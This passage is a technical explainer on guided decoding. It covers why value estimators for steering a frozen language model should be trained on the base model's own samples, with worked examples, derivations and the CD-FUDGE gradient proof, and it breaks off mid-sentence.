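# Why value estimators for guided decoding are trained on the base model's own samples

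## How a score for unfinished text steers a frozen model

Guided decoding is a family of methods for controlling what a language model writes without changing its weights. Fine-tuning, the more common approach, trains the weights further, and developers have to repeat it whenever the goal or the model changes. In guided decoding, a second model, usually a smaller one, reads the text so far and estimates how well it is likely to turn out, and that estimate influences what comes next. People use this to make responses safer, more formal or longer, or to get more correct answers in mathematics.

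The second model has to score unfinished text, which is difficult because how the text turns out depends on which model finishes it.

### One token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the response written so far (together, the prefix), it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it to the prefix, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

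Any rule for choosing the next token is a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The base model is the frozen model being guided, together with its prompt and sampling settings, because those also change what it writes. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) defines the base distribution as what the model produces when it runs with the decoder's own temperature (a setting that makes sampling more or less random), stopping rule and length limit. A different model is a different policy, and a human writer also counts as one in the mathematics.

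Most of the properties people want in a text are properties of the finished text. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) defines a sequence-level oracle as a function that takes a prompt and a complete response and returns 1 or 0. In one of the paper's tasks, the oracle simply checks whether all the required keywords appear. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) wrote a checker for whether the second line of a couplet is in iambic pentameter, rhymes with the first line and ends a sentence. An oracle can also return scores other than 1 and 0. A reward model, for example, learns from human choices between pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher score.

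None of these oracles can be used directly to choose the seventh token, because they judge only finished text. A half-written line of verse, for example, has no rhyme to check yet. Some methods run a reward model on the unfinished response anyway and use its score. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such scores have no guaranteed meaning, because training on complete responses constrains only the scores of complete responses. Its extreme example is a reward model that returns zero for every prefix and the right score at the last token. This model fits its training data perfectly, but a base model guided by it writes as if unguided until the final token. Real networks generalise, so their scores for prefixes are probably more useful than this, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

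Best-of-K sampling avoids the need to score unfinished text. It draws K complete responses from the base model, runs the oracle on each, and returns the one with the highest score. This works well, but it requires generating K responses to return one, and K has to be enormous when the base model rarely succeeds. On Yang and Klein's couplet task, unguided GPT-2 Medium had a success rate of zero over 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets.

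### The rule for a yes/no attribute

Take an attribute *a*, such as formality, that the finished response either has or lacks. The aim is to draw the next token from the base model's distribution *given that the finished response will have the attribute*. Bayes' rule rewrites that distribution in terms of two quantities that are easier to get at:

P(token | prefix, a) = P(a | prefix + token) × P(token | prefix) / P(a | prefix)

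The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the result. The base model already computes P(token | prefix). To estimate the remaining term, P(a | prefix + token), Yang and Klein train a classifier that reads a prefix and predicts whether the completed text will have the attribute. This prediction lets the method plan a little. In one couplet, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. The guided model could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

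As a made-up example, suppose the prefix is "Do you", the attribute is formality, and only three tokens are possible. The last column applies the rule for numerical rewards, derived below, with strength λ = 5.

| Next token | Base probability | Chance the finished text is formal | After Bayes' rule | After exp(λV), λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| need | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
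| require | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the two middle columns gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09. These sum to 0.36, which is P(a | prefix), the chance, before the next token is chosen, of a formal ending. Dividing each product by 0.36 gives the Bayes column.

When the rule is applied at every step of a response, each step's denominator cancels the numerator of the step before. The response's probability is then its base probability, times 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails, divided by the base model's overall pass rate on the prompt. Sampling the base model repeatedly and discarding every failure gives the same distribution, but the rule avoids generating responses only to discard them. Meng and colleagues derive the same rule by looking for the distribution closest to the base model among those that never produce a failing response.

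The cancellation requires both factors to describe text from the same model. P(a | prefix + token) has to be the probability that the *base model's* ending has the attribute. This condition fails when the classifier is trained on text with a different distribution, which is the objection Meng and colleagues raise to FUDGE.

### Value, and the policy inside it

The general name for this quantity is value. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix as the expected reward of the finished response when the base model writes the rest:

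V(prefix) = E[ oracle score of prefix + continuation ], with the continuation drawn from the base model

For a yes/no oracle, the value V of unfinished text is the probability that the finished text will pass, so Bayes' rule amounts to multiplying each base probability by a value. Computing V exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, and there are far too many, so a trained model called a value estimator predicts it instead.

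The value of a prefix depends on the policy that completes it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses V for the value under the base policy and V^q for the value under some other policy q. Consider a half-finished solution to an equation, correct so far, with the hard step still to come. A strong solver might finish it correctly nine times in ten and a weak one twice in ten, so the same text would have a value of 0.9 under the strong solver and 0.2 under the weak one. The value can also depend on a length limit. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a response that runs past the limit as a failure, so a tighter limit can lower the value of the same prefix under the same model.

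Averaging over the base model's endings is one way to score a prefix. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion, however unlikely. A prefix can then score highly even if the base model would nearly always complete it badly.

A rollout is a response, or the rest of one, sampled from a model to see how it ends. On-policy data is training text written by the policy whose value we want to estimate; off-policy data comes from some other policy. The ending matters most in determining which policy's value an estimator learns. Wang and colleagues took partial solutions from four models of different sizes, then used the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to write all the endings that supplied the labels. With enough data, their estimator learns the value under that small model, whichever model began the solution.

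### The rule for a numerical reward

A numerical reward has no pass or fail to condition on, so Mudgal and colleagues set the problem up as a trade-off between reward and drift. Write *s* for the prefix, p(z|s) for the base model's probability of token *z*, and π(z|s) for the probability under the guided policy. The gain from guidance at this token is the rise in expected value:

A = Σ π(z|s) V(s+z) − V(s)

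The cost is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(z|s) log[ π(z|s) / p(z|s) ]

Both sums run over all candidate tokens. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as π puts weight on tokens that the base model finds unlikely. A large drift tends to damage fluency and other things that the reward doesn't measure. The objective is λA − KL(π‖p), where λ sets how much drift a gain in value is worth. Theorem 2.1 of Mudgal and colleagues gives the unique best policy:

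π(z|s) = p(z|s) exp(λV(s+z)) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one.

To prove this, we first combine both parts of the objective into a single logarithm, using the fact that λV is the logarithm of exp(λV). If we write q(z|s) for the right-hand side of the theorem, the objective becomes −KL(π‖q) + log Z(s) − λV(s). Only the first term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best π is q.

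At λ = 0 the exponential rule leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, and as λ grows, high-value tokens get most of the probability. The table shows that the two rules can give quite different results. Bayes' rule gives zero probability to a token that guarantees failure, because its value is zero. When values lie between 0 and 1, the exponential rule can multiply the odds of one token over another by at most exp(λ), about 148 at λ = 5, so it still samples such a token occasionally.

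The theorem applies to a token-by-token objective, which Mudgal and colleagues note is more restrictive than the usual one, which trades reward against drift over whole responses. V is defined as if the unguided base model wrote everything after the current token, but in practice the guidance continues. The exact solution to the usual objective replaces λV with the soft value, the logarithm of the expected exponentiated reward over base-model continuations.

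### Reweighting tokens or choosing blocks

Tokenwise guidance applies one of these rules at every step. In code, it adds a weighted score to each token's log-probability, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still gives as the standard form. Scoring every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Yang and Klein score only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) takes a similar shortcut.

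Blockwise guidance selects among the base model's samples without changing its token probabilities. The base model writes K alternative blocks of M tokens each, the estimator scores the prefix extended by each block, and the decoder keeps the highest-scoring block and repeats the process from there. Mudgal and colleagues introduced this as a middle course between tokenwise control and best-of-K. It becomes best-of-K when each block is as long as the response and the oracle does the scoring. With shorter blocks, a user waits for M tokens instead of K whole responses before seeing text, and K can be smaller than in best-of-K. With response length as the reward, blockwise guidance with K = 6 gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-K with K = 50.

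The advantage was less clear on harder rewards. When Mudgal and colleagues steered dialogue towards helpful and harmless replies, tokenwise guidance did only slightly better than the fine-tuned baselines and blockwise guidance did much better, but neither matched best-of-K. Longer blocks worked better, up to 32 tokens, the longest they tried. Later work on reasoning uses far longer blocks. Wang and colleagues found that 4,096 tokens worked best. At that length, running the estimator takes less than one percent of the computation used to generate the text. *KARL* (2026) also selects among candidate continuations using a small value model trained on the steered model's own rollouts.

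Picking the best block only requires the estimator to rank the candidates correctly. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) makes the same point about best-of-K, since its objective stays the same under any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order. Tokenwise reweighting also needs correct differences between the candidates' values under the exponential rule, or correct ratios under Bayes' rule. Suppose an estimator reports half the true value for every token in the table. The best choice is still "require", but its probability under the exponential rule falls from 0.63 to 0.32. The Bayes column doesn't change, because the common factor cancels.

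Einbinder and colleagues calculated how much errors in the value estimates can distort the exponential rule. If no estimate is off by more than η, the probability of any set of next tokens shifts by at most tanh(λη/2). With λ = 5 and errors of up to 0.1, the shift can reach about 24 percentage points at a single token. They propose a cruder rule that discards every token whose value falls below a threshold and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged. Errors then matter only for tokens near the threshold.

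When they added random noise to the estimates, their rule produced more harmless responses than the exponential rule in 14 of 15 settings. But the noise hardly hurt the exponential rule either. On one dataset, its rate of harmless responses fell from 0.905 to 0.890 under the heaviest noise, which is within the margin of error. The test was mild because they ran the exponential rule at λ = 0.2, where even an error of 0.5 can shift only about five percentage points of probability at any one token.

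Unlike random noise, which has no preferred direction, an estimator that has learned the value under the wrong policy can err the same way at token after token. It can also rank the options wrongly. Suppose a problem can be solved by a short, risky method or a long, safe one. A strong solver may do better with the risky method and a weak solver with the safe one, so an estimator fitted to the strong solver's endings would steer the weak solver toward the wrong method, whether it guides decoding by block or by token. The estimator outputs only a number, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which policy's continuations it is based on.

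## What a classifier learns from text the base model did not write

An estimator's training data determines whose continuations its scores are based on. Many value estimators are trained on existing text that people had already labelled, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Such text is easy to obtain, and guidance based on it often works. But an estimator trained this way learns how texts turn out when their original writers finish them. If the base model would finish the same texts differently, guidance can give worse results than no guidance.

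### The FUDGE recipe

The simplest training method is the one in Yang and Klein's FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation). It starts from a set of finished texts, each labeled 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. It cuts every text into all its prefixes, so a text of 20 tokens yields 20 training examples, and gives each prefix the label of the finished text. If a sentence turned out formal, its first word and its first half both count as formal examples. The method then trains a prefix classifier to predict the label from the prefix alone.

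Copying the label works even though most first words are neither formal nor informal, because the same opening occurs in many texts. If 30 percent of the sentences that begin "Do you" are formal, then 30 percent of the examples with that opening have the label 1, and the best-fitting prediction is 0.3. For openings that occur only once, the network has to generalise from similar ones.

The classifier can be small. Yang and Klein use LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with three layers of 300 units. The classifier must split text into the same tokens as the base model because, at each step, it scores the prefix extended by each candidate token. Even so, none of their test sets took more than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

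### Who wrote FUDGE's training text

FUDGE's training recipe works with text from any source. Meng and colleagues object that the classifier and the base model describe different distributions, but this was true of only one of the three tasks in Yang and Klein's experiments.

| Task | Base model | Classifier's training text | Unguided → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing couplets | GPT-2 Medium | 10 million GPT-2 Medium samples | Success rate 0 → 0.44 |
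| Staying on a topic | GPT-2 Medium | The same 10 million samples | Topic-word score 0.22 → 0.59 |
| Formal translation | Marian, Spanish to English | GYAFC, sentences written by people | Formality 0.45 → 0.51 |

For the couplets, Yang and Klein cut random fragments of roughly 10 to 30 syllables from the GPT-2 samples and removed up to ten syllables from the end of each. The classifiers read what was left and predicted a property of the whole fragment. There was one classifier each for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and the decoder added up their log-predictions, which assumes that the three properties are independent. The samples contained almost no correct couplets, but the guided model still succeeded on 44 percent of Shakespeare's opening lines. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on similar data reached 21 percent. (Shakespeare's own second lines scored 45 percent, largely because the checker rejects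 loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations.)

For topic control, the classifier predicts whether a given word will appear later in the text, and the decoder favours tokens that make words from a topic list more likely to follow. The score in the table counts related words that were not on the list. Human raters judged 78 percent of the guided texts to be on topic, against 16 percent of the unguided ones. A baseline that raised the probability of the listed words without looking ahead often just repeated them, and it scored 0.14, worse than no guidance.

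The translation task is the off-policy one. The base model, a Marian model, translated transcripts of informal Spanish phone calls, and the goal was more formal English. The classifier learned from GYAFC sentences about entertainment and music, so its labels reflect how people finish English sentences, not how the Marian model finishes translations. It also did not receive the Spanish as input. A translation model's next words depend heavily on what remains to be translated, so the same English prefix can have a high value for one source sentence and a low one for another. Yang and Klein instead assume that formality is independent of the Spanish input.

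Formality rose by only 0.06 in this task, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. The small gain in formality may be due to the classifier's training text, or to the task itself, since a translator has less freedom than a model writing about a topic. Yang and Klein didn't train a second classifier on Marian's own output, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Meng and colleagues later guided formal translation with an estimator trained on the base model's samples.

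### Reviews, comments and conversations

Other guided decoding methods rely entirely on labelled corpora. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write text with or without an attribute, depending on a code at the start, and then used it to guide a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Their training texts were IMDb film reviews for sentiment, online comments from the Jigsaw dataset for toxicity, and AG News articles for topics.

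At each step, Krause and colleagues' method compares how probable the text so far is under the two codes and applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of the attribute. If the small model fit its corpus perfectly and the method didn't also adjust for length, the result would be the same probability that a FUDGE classifier learns from that corpus. The method is faster because two passes through the small model score the entire vocabulary.

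Sentiment models trained on film reviews can change the tone of other text, usually without making it resemble a film review. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from their small sentiment models, raters said that 55 to 65 percent of it resembled film reviews. When they used the same models to guide continuations of books, the figure was 2 to 16 percent. On a five-point scale of positivity, unguided text scored 3.18, text guided towards positive sentiment scored up to 3.85, and text guided towards negative sentiment scored as low as 1.85. Words like "cinematic" are common in both kinds of review, so their effect largely disappears when the method compares the positive and negative codes.

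Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, compare two separate models, an "expert" fine-tuned on text with the attribute and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on text without it. The guided probability of a token is

π(z|s) ∝ p(z|s) × [ P⁺(z|s) / P⁻(z|s) ]^α

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities under the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues used about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic and 1.4 million that none had. For sentiment, they used about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative film reviews. This guidance cut the chance that GPT-2 Large would write something toxic at least once in 25 attempts from 52 to 13 percent.

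The ratio in this formula is also a comparison of values. Applying Bayes' rule to both models gives

P⁺(z|s) / P⁻(z|s) = odds(s+z) / odds(s)

where odds(s) is the probability that a text in the corpus beginning with *s* has the attribute, divided by the probability that it doesn't. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the method favours tokens after which the *corpus's* authors were more likely to produce the attribute.

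Researchers still train prefix classifiers on ready-made corpora. In *ECO Decoding*, Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) trained FUDGE classifiers on DailyDialog, a set of English conversations, and used them to steer the dialogue model DialoGPT. The replies had the requested emotion 77 percent of the time, but the requested type of speech act (informing, asking, directing or committing) only 41 percent of the time. Director, a method that builds the classifier into the language model, reached 71 percent on speech acts with the same corpus and dialogue model, so FUDGE's low figure can't be due to the corpus alone.

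### Reward models applied to prefixes

Another shortcut is to take a reward model trained on complete responses and run it on unfinished ones. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) did this with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 112,000 training examples in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. At each step, the reward model scores the prefix extended by each of the ten most likely tokens. The decoder adds the weighted score to the base model's own score for that token and picks the token with the highest total. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still used this method as a baseline, with 25 candidates per step.

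Khanov and colleagues report an average reward 19.6 percent higher with guidance than without. They measured it with the same reward model that guided decoding, so some increase was to be expected. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the guided response as good as or better than the unguided one in 64 percent of comparisons.

Rashid and colleagues proved that such a reward model's scores for prefixes can be arbitrary, yet the method works. One explanation is that the network treats a prefix as a complete, short response. Its score then measures how good the text would be if it stopped there, and doesn't depend on how any writer would continue it. This fits Khanov and colleagues' finding that the average reward fell again once they gave the reward model too much weight. They suspect that high weights favour short-term gains.

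Rashid and colleagues address this by training the reward model on prefixes. They cut both responses in each pair to the same length and assume that the beginning of the preferred response is also preferred. This applies FUDGE's label copying to pairs. According to their Lemma 2, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the difference between the scores of two prefixes converges to the log-odds that the first prefix's full response beats the second's, with both responses drawn from the preference dataset. Training on prefixes makes the scores meaningful, but they describe how the dataset's responses end, and people or models other than the base model usually wrote those responses.

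In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, this off-policy reward model beat an on-policy estimator. In summarising Reddit posts, it raised the average reward from −0.11 without guidance to 2.36. Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding, with an estimator trained on the base model's own rollouts, reached 0.32, and a reward model trained only on complete summaries reached 1.57. The off-policy method also did better on dialogue and general instructions.

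This is evidence against a strict rule that training text must come from the base model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the text. The methods also train differently, since one learns from pairs and the other by regression on single scores. And the rollout-trained estimator hardly worked here, so training on the base model's own samples evidently doesn't guarantee a good estimator. The gain over no guidance was 0.43, with standard errors of about 0.3 on both averages, whereas Mudgal and colleagues had found clear improvements with the same method.

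### The value that training converges to

The bias from using someone else's text follows from what a classifier or regression model does with unlimited data. Let μ be the policy that wrote the training texts, and suppose that a proportion *m* of μ's texts beginning with the prefix *s* have label 1. If the estimator predicts *v* for this prefix, its average squared error is

m(1 − v)² + (1 − m)v²

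Setting the derivative to zero gives v = m. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has the same minimum. For labels that aren't just 0 or 1, the best prediction under squared error is the average label. So with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction for *s* converges to V^μ(s), the value under μ, not the base model's value V(s). More data from μ brings the estimate closer to V^μ but doesn't remove the difference between V^μ and V. When Mudgal and colleagues prove that FUDGE's training method finds the right values, they therefore require the training texts to be rollouts of the base model.

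The difference between the two values is

V^μ(s) − V(s) = Σ [ μ(c|s) − p(c|s) ] r(s+c)

where the sum runs over all continuations *c*, p is the base model and r is the oracle score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when r is 1 for every continuation that μ favours more than the base model does, and 0 for all others. It then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of continuations. So the value gap can never exceed the total variation distance.

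The distance between whole continuations is hard to measure, but the gap also breaks down by token. Let μ write from *s* to the end, and track the base model's value V along the way. It starts at V(s) and ends at the oracle score of the finished text, so the total change is the sum of the changes at each token. Averaging over everything μ might write gives

V^μ(s) − V(s) = Σ E[ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ]

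where sₜ is the prefix after μ has written *t* more tokens. Each term is the average amount by which μ's choice of token raises or lowers the base model's chances. A writer who makes slightly better choices than the base model at every step therefore builds up a large gap over a long text.

V(sₜ) is the average of V over the base model's choices for the next token. Each term therefore compares an average under μ's next-token distribution with an average under the base model's, and it can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions. So the whole gap is at most the sum of the expected per-token distances. Even a small average distance of 0.01 per token allows a gap of up to 0.5 over a 50-token continuation. If the distance is exactly 0.01 at every prefix, the limit is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39.

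These limits are worst cases. Two writers can produce completely different continuations and still succeed equally often. For example, if one always uses British spelling and the other American, the distance between their long texts is close to 1, but the texts may be equally likely to be polite. For long continuations, the bound is often too loose to be informative, and only an experiment can show how large the gap is.

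### When guidance makes things worse

A made-up example shows how a gap can reverse the effect of guidance. The base model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible next tokens, A and B. Token A might begin an elaborate comparison, and B a plain explanation. After A, human writers end well 90 percent of the time and the base model 30 percent. After B, both end well 60 percent of the time.

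Suppose a value estimator guides only this choice, and the base model writes the rest alone. Without guidance, the base model succeeds 45 percent of the time, the average of 30 percent after A and 60 percent after B. An estimator trained on human text gives A a value of 0.9 and B a value of 0.6. Applying Bayes' rule with these values raises the probability of A to 0.6, and the success rate falls to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 percent. With the base model's own values, the probability of A falls to one third, and the success rate rises to 50 percent.

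| Values used | Bayes' rule | exp(λV), λ = 5 | Always take the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Values for human writers | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| Values for the base model | 50% | 55% | 60% |

The more strongly a decoding rule follows the value estimates, the more it gains from correct values and loses from wrong ones. The estimator trained on human text is perfectly accurate about human writers, so testing it on held-out human text would not reveal that its values are wrong for the base model.

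Under Bayes' rule, a short formula gives the success rate after one guided token. If V̂ is the estimated value and V the true one, then

success rate = average of V + Cov(V̂, V) / average of V̂

where the averages and the covariance are over the base model's next-token probabilities. Guidance helps at this token if the estimated and true values rise and fall together across the candidates, and it hurts if they move in opposite directions. In the example, the covariance is −0.0225 with human values. Dividing by their average of 0.75 gives the loss of three percentage points.

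This probably explains why guidance from classifiers trained on film reviews and online comments works as well as it does. An insult makes a text toxic whoever finishes it, so the tokens that lower the value when commenters write the rest also lower it when GPT-2 does. The estimated values may be wrong, but their covariance with the true values is strongly positive. The estimates are more likely to mislead when success depends on a difficult ending, as in the earlier example of the half-finished equation.

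### Prefixes missing from the data

The analysis so far assumes that the training data contains many examples of every prefix. But the training loss weights each prefix by how often μ generated it, so a prefix that μ never generated contributes nothing. The estimator's output on such a prefix depends on how the network generalises, and may be far from both V^μ and V.

An estimator trained on human text may also be unreliable on text unlike anything in its training data. This is a separate fault from learning the wrong continuations. In the example above, the estimates were accurate for human writers at both tokens, but on unfamiliar text they may not be accurate for any writer. Language models make this likely because they write things that people seldom do. In one of Khanov and colleagues' examples, the unguided model asks a user three times how many strings of Christmas lights they want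 to connect. Careful human writing contains few such loops, so an estimator trained on it has little basis for scoring a text that is starting to repeat itself.

Training on the base model's own samples doesn't fully solve this if the prompts differ. In the couplet task, the classifiers still worked even though Yang and Klein describe their GPT-2 samples as completely different from the test domain of Shakespeare's sonnets. Metre and rhyme depend mainly on the last few syllables, which may be why the classifiers carried over.

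*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that a controlled decoding estimator trained on an offline dataset failed to improve Llama3-8B-Instruct. Results got worse with one reward model and barely changed with another. The paper suggests that the training prompts led to different kinds of responses than the evaluation prompts did, so the estimator had to score unfamiliar text. That is plausible, but the result also depended on the reward model, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

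### Shifted label proportions

A corpus can also contain the right texts in the wrong proportions. People who train classifiers often balance their data so that half the examples have the attribute, because on uneven data a classifier can do well by always predicting the more common label. Krause and colleagues trained their toxicity model on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the overall class probabilities out of Bayes' rule because its training data has equal amounts of text for each class. Both choices give good classifiers, but they change the values those classifiers estimate.

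Suppose 10 percent of the base model's texts are formal, and we balance a set of its samples by keeping every formal text and one in nine of the others. If a prefix has a true value of 0.1, then out of 100 texts that begin with it, 10 are formal and 90 are not. Balancing keeps 10 of each, so the classifier learns a value of 0.5. For a prefix with a true value of 0.2, balancing keeps 20 formal texts and about 9 of the 80 others, so the classifier learns 0.69.

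In general, balancing multiplies the odds of the attribute by the same factor at every prefix. If the true proportion is π and the proportion in the training set is π′, then

new odds = old odds × [ π′ / (1 − π′) ] / [ π / (1 − π) ]

For a change from 10 to 50 percent, the factor is 9. The order of the values stays the same, so a decoder that picks the highest-scoring block makes the same choices. But tokenwise guidance becomes too weak. Under Bayes' rule, the second prefix in the example should get twice the weight of the first, but with balanced data it gets only 1.4 times the weight.

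If the desired attribute is common, balancing has the opposite effect. Suppose 90 percent of the base model's texts are harmless, and two candidate tokens have true values of 0.8 and 0.9. Balancing lowers the estimates to 0.31 and 0.5, so the better token's advantage grows from a factor of 1.13 to 1.63. Most of what GPT-2 writes is not toxic, so Krause and colleagues' even split probably strengthened their guidance against toxicity. They also strengthened it deliberately by raising the attribute's probability to a power greater than 1.

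This fault is the easiest to correct. Dividing the odds by 9 restores the true values. In code, this means subtracting log 9 (about 2.2) from the classifier's output before converting it to a probability. The correction is exact if the training set differs from the base model's output only in its label proportions. It requires knowing how often the base model produces the attribute, and the direct way to find out is to sample the model and score the results. Yang and Klein left their metre classifier's data unbalanced for simplicity, though they thought balancing would probably improve performance. Balancing might have made training easier, but without this correction it would also have shifted the values.

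When the training text comes from another writer, the label proportions can be wrong even without balancing, because that writer may write formally more or less often than the base model does. Adjusting the overall proportion fixes only part of the error. The writer's continuations still differ from the base model's in ways that vary by prefix, and correcting for that requires weighting each text separately.

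### Which errors cancel

If the estimated values are all off by the same factor, that factor cancels under Bayes' rule, so the error is harmless. Each of the other decoding rules has its own kind of harmless error.

| Decoding rule | Weight of a token | Error that cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | p × V | The same factor on every candidate's value |
| Exponential rule | p × exp(λV) | The same constant added to every candidate's value |
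| Expert and anti-expert | p × odds^α | The same factor on every candidate's odds |
| Highest score wins | None | Any error that keeps the order the same |

Under Bayes' rule, values trained on human text guide decoding exactly as values trained on the base model's samples would if human writers succeed twice as often as the base model after every candidate token. The same is true under the exponential rule if they succeed 20 percentage points more often after every candidate. This factor or difference may change from one step to the next, because the decoder only compares candidates within a step. Yang and Klein rely on this for their rhyme classifier, whose outputs aren't true probabilities.

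Changing the label proportions multiplies every candidate's odds by the same factor. This factor cancels exactly in Liu and colleagues' method, so it doesn't matter that their training set has almost nine times as many non-toxic comments as toxic ones. It doesn't cancel under Bayes' rule or the exponential rule. Under the exponential rule with λ = 5, a token with a true value of 0.2 should have an advantage of 1.65 to 1 over an equally probable one with a value of 0.1. Balancing the labels raises these values to 0.69 and 0.5, which increases the advantage to 2.6 to 1. Guidance is then too strong, whereas the same shift made it too weak under Bayes' rule. For true values of 0.8 and 0.9, balancing pushes both values close to 1, which makes guidance under the exponential rule far too weak.

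Errors that don't cancel grow with the strength of the guidance, because raising a ratio to a power also raises its error to that power. At α = 3.2, the strength Liu and colleagues used for sentiment, a ratio that is 1.5 times too high becomes 3.7 times too high. Zhong and colleagues found that fluency collapses in several methods once the strength passes a critical point. In their example, the text so far is "The painting" and the goal is positive sentiment. The classifier scores "good" at 0.91 and "of" at 0.375, a ratio of 2.4. At a strength of 5, that ratio becomes 84, which is enough to produce "The painting good".

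They compress the scores so that the ratio starts at 1.45 and grows only to about 6 at a strength of 5. In their sentiment tests, this kept perplexity, which is lower for fluent text, at 27, compared with 52 for Liu and colleagues' method and 170 for Krause and colleagues'. It also produced the desired sentiment slightly more often than either method. Compression limits the damage from exaggerated differences between tokens, but it doesn't change how the tokens are ranked, so it can't help where the tokens that would work for the corpus's writers differ from those that would work for the base model.

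## Labelling the base model's own samples

The most direct way to learn the base model's values is to let the base model write the training text. This is rollout labelling, and it follows the FUDGE recipe without the ready-made corpus:

1. Collect prompts like the ones the guided model will receive.
2. Have the base model write a complete response to each, with the sampling settings it will have during guided decoding.
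3. Score each complete response with the oracle.
4. Train the estimator to predict this score from every prefix of the response, with squared error for numerical scores or cross-entropy for yes/no labels.

Mudgal and colleagues call the squared-error version CD-FUDGE, where CD stands for controlled decoding. *KARL* trained its four-billion-parameter value model with cross-entropy. It drew the samples after the steered model had finished reinforcement learning, so they came from that model's final weights.

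### The step that depends on the writer

Mudgal and colleagues prove that CD-FUDGE trains towards the base model's value. Write s_t for the prompt plus the first *t* tokens of a response *y*, r(y) for the oracle's score, and V_θ for an estimator with parameters θ. Ideally, training would minimise the squared distance to the true value, averaged over responses *y* from the base model:

L*(θ) = E[ ½ Σ (V_θ(s_t) − V(s_t))² ]

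Nobody can compute this loss, because V is unknown. CD-FUDGE puts the score of the sampled response in its place:

L_F(θ) = E[ ½ Σ (V_θ(s_t) − r(y))² ]

Both sums run over the positions *t* in the response. Lemma C.1 states that the two losses have the same gradient, so training on the second moves the parameters, on average, exactly as training on the first would. The proof goes like this for each position:

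1. Expand the square in L_F into ½V_θ(s_t)² − V_θ(s_t) r(y) + ½r(y)².
2. Drop the last term. It doesn't contain θ, so it doesn't affect the gradient.
3. Keep the first term, which also appears when we expand L*.
4. **Average the middle term over the tokens that come after s_t, holding s_t fixed.** V_θ(s_t) is then a constant, and the average of r(y) is V(s_t). The term becomes −V_θ(s_t) V(s_t).
5. Compare the result, ½V_θ(s_t)² − V_θ(s_t) V(s_t), with the expansion of L*. They differ only by ½V(s_t)², which doesn't contain θ either.

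Step 4 uses the law of total expectation to take an average in two stages. (The printed proof mistakenly has the value of the whole response here instead of the value of the prefix.) Step 4 is the only step that depends on what generated the text. The average score over the remaining tokens equals V(s_t) because the base model generates those tokens. If another source μ supplied the responses, the average would be V^μ(s_t), and the rest of the proof would hold with V^μ in place of V.

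The proof holds no matter what wrote the tokens before s_t. If another model wrote them, the loss weights prefixes differently, but the target at each prefix stays the same. This is why Wang and colleagues could let larger models begin some of their mathematics solutions. They copy the outcome only to prefixes that stop inside the ending, which the base model wrote, because a larger model wrote part of what follows any earlier prefix.

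Response length is a simple example of what a predictor learns from squared error. *How Much is Left?* (2026) fits a linear model to a language model's internal states at the end of the prompt to predict how long the response will be. Since the length varies each time the language model answers the same prompt, the prediction is near the centre of the distribution of lengths and can't be used to determine how long any particular response will be.

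### What the convergence theorem assumes

The lemma is about average gradients. Theorem C.2 adds that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each small batch of examples, reaches the best parameters θ*. It makes four assumptions: the loss is Lipschitz (it changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change), a minimum exists, the average squared size of the gradients stays bounded, and the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. For some constant c > 0, this last condition requires

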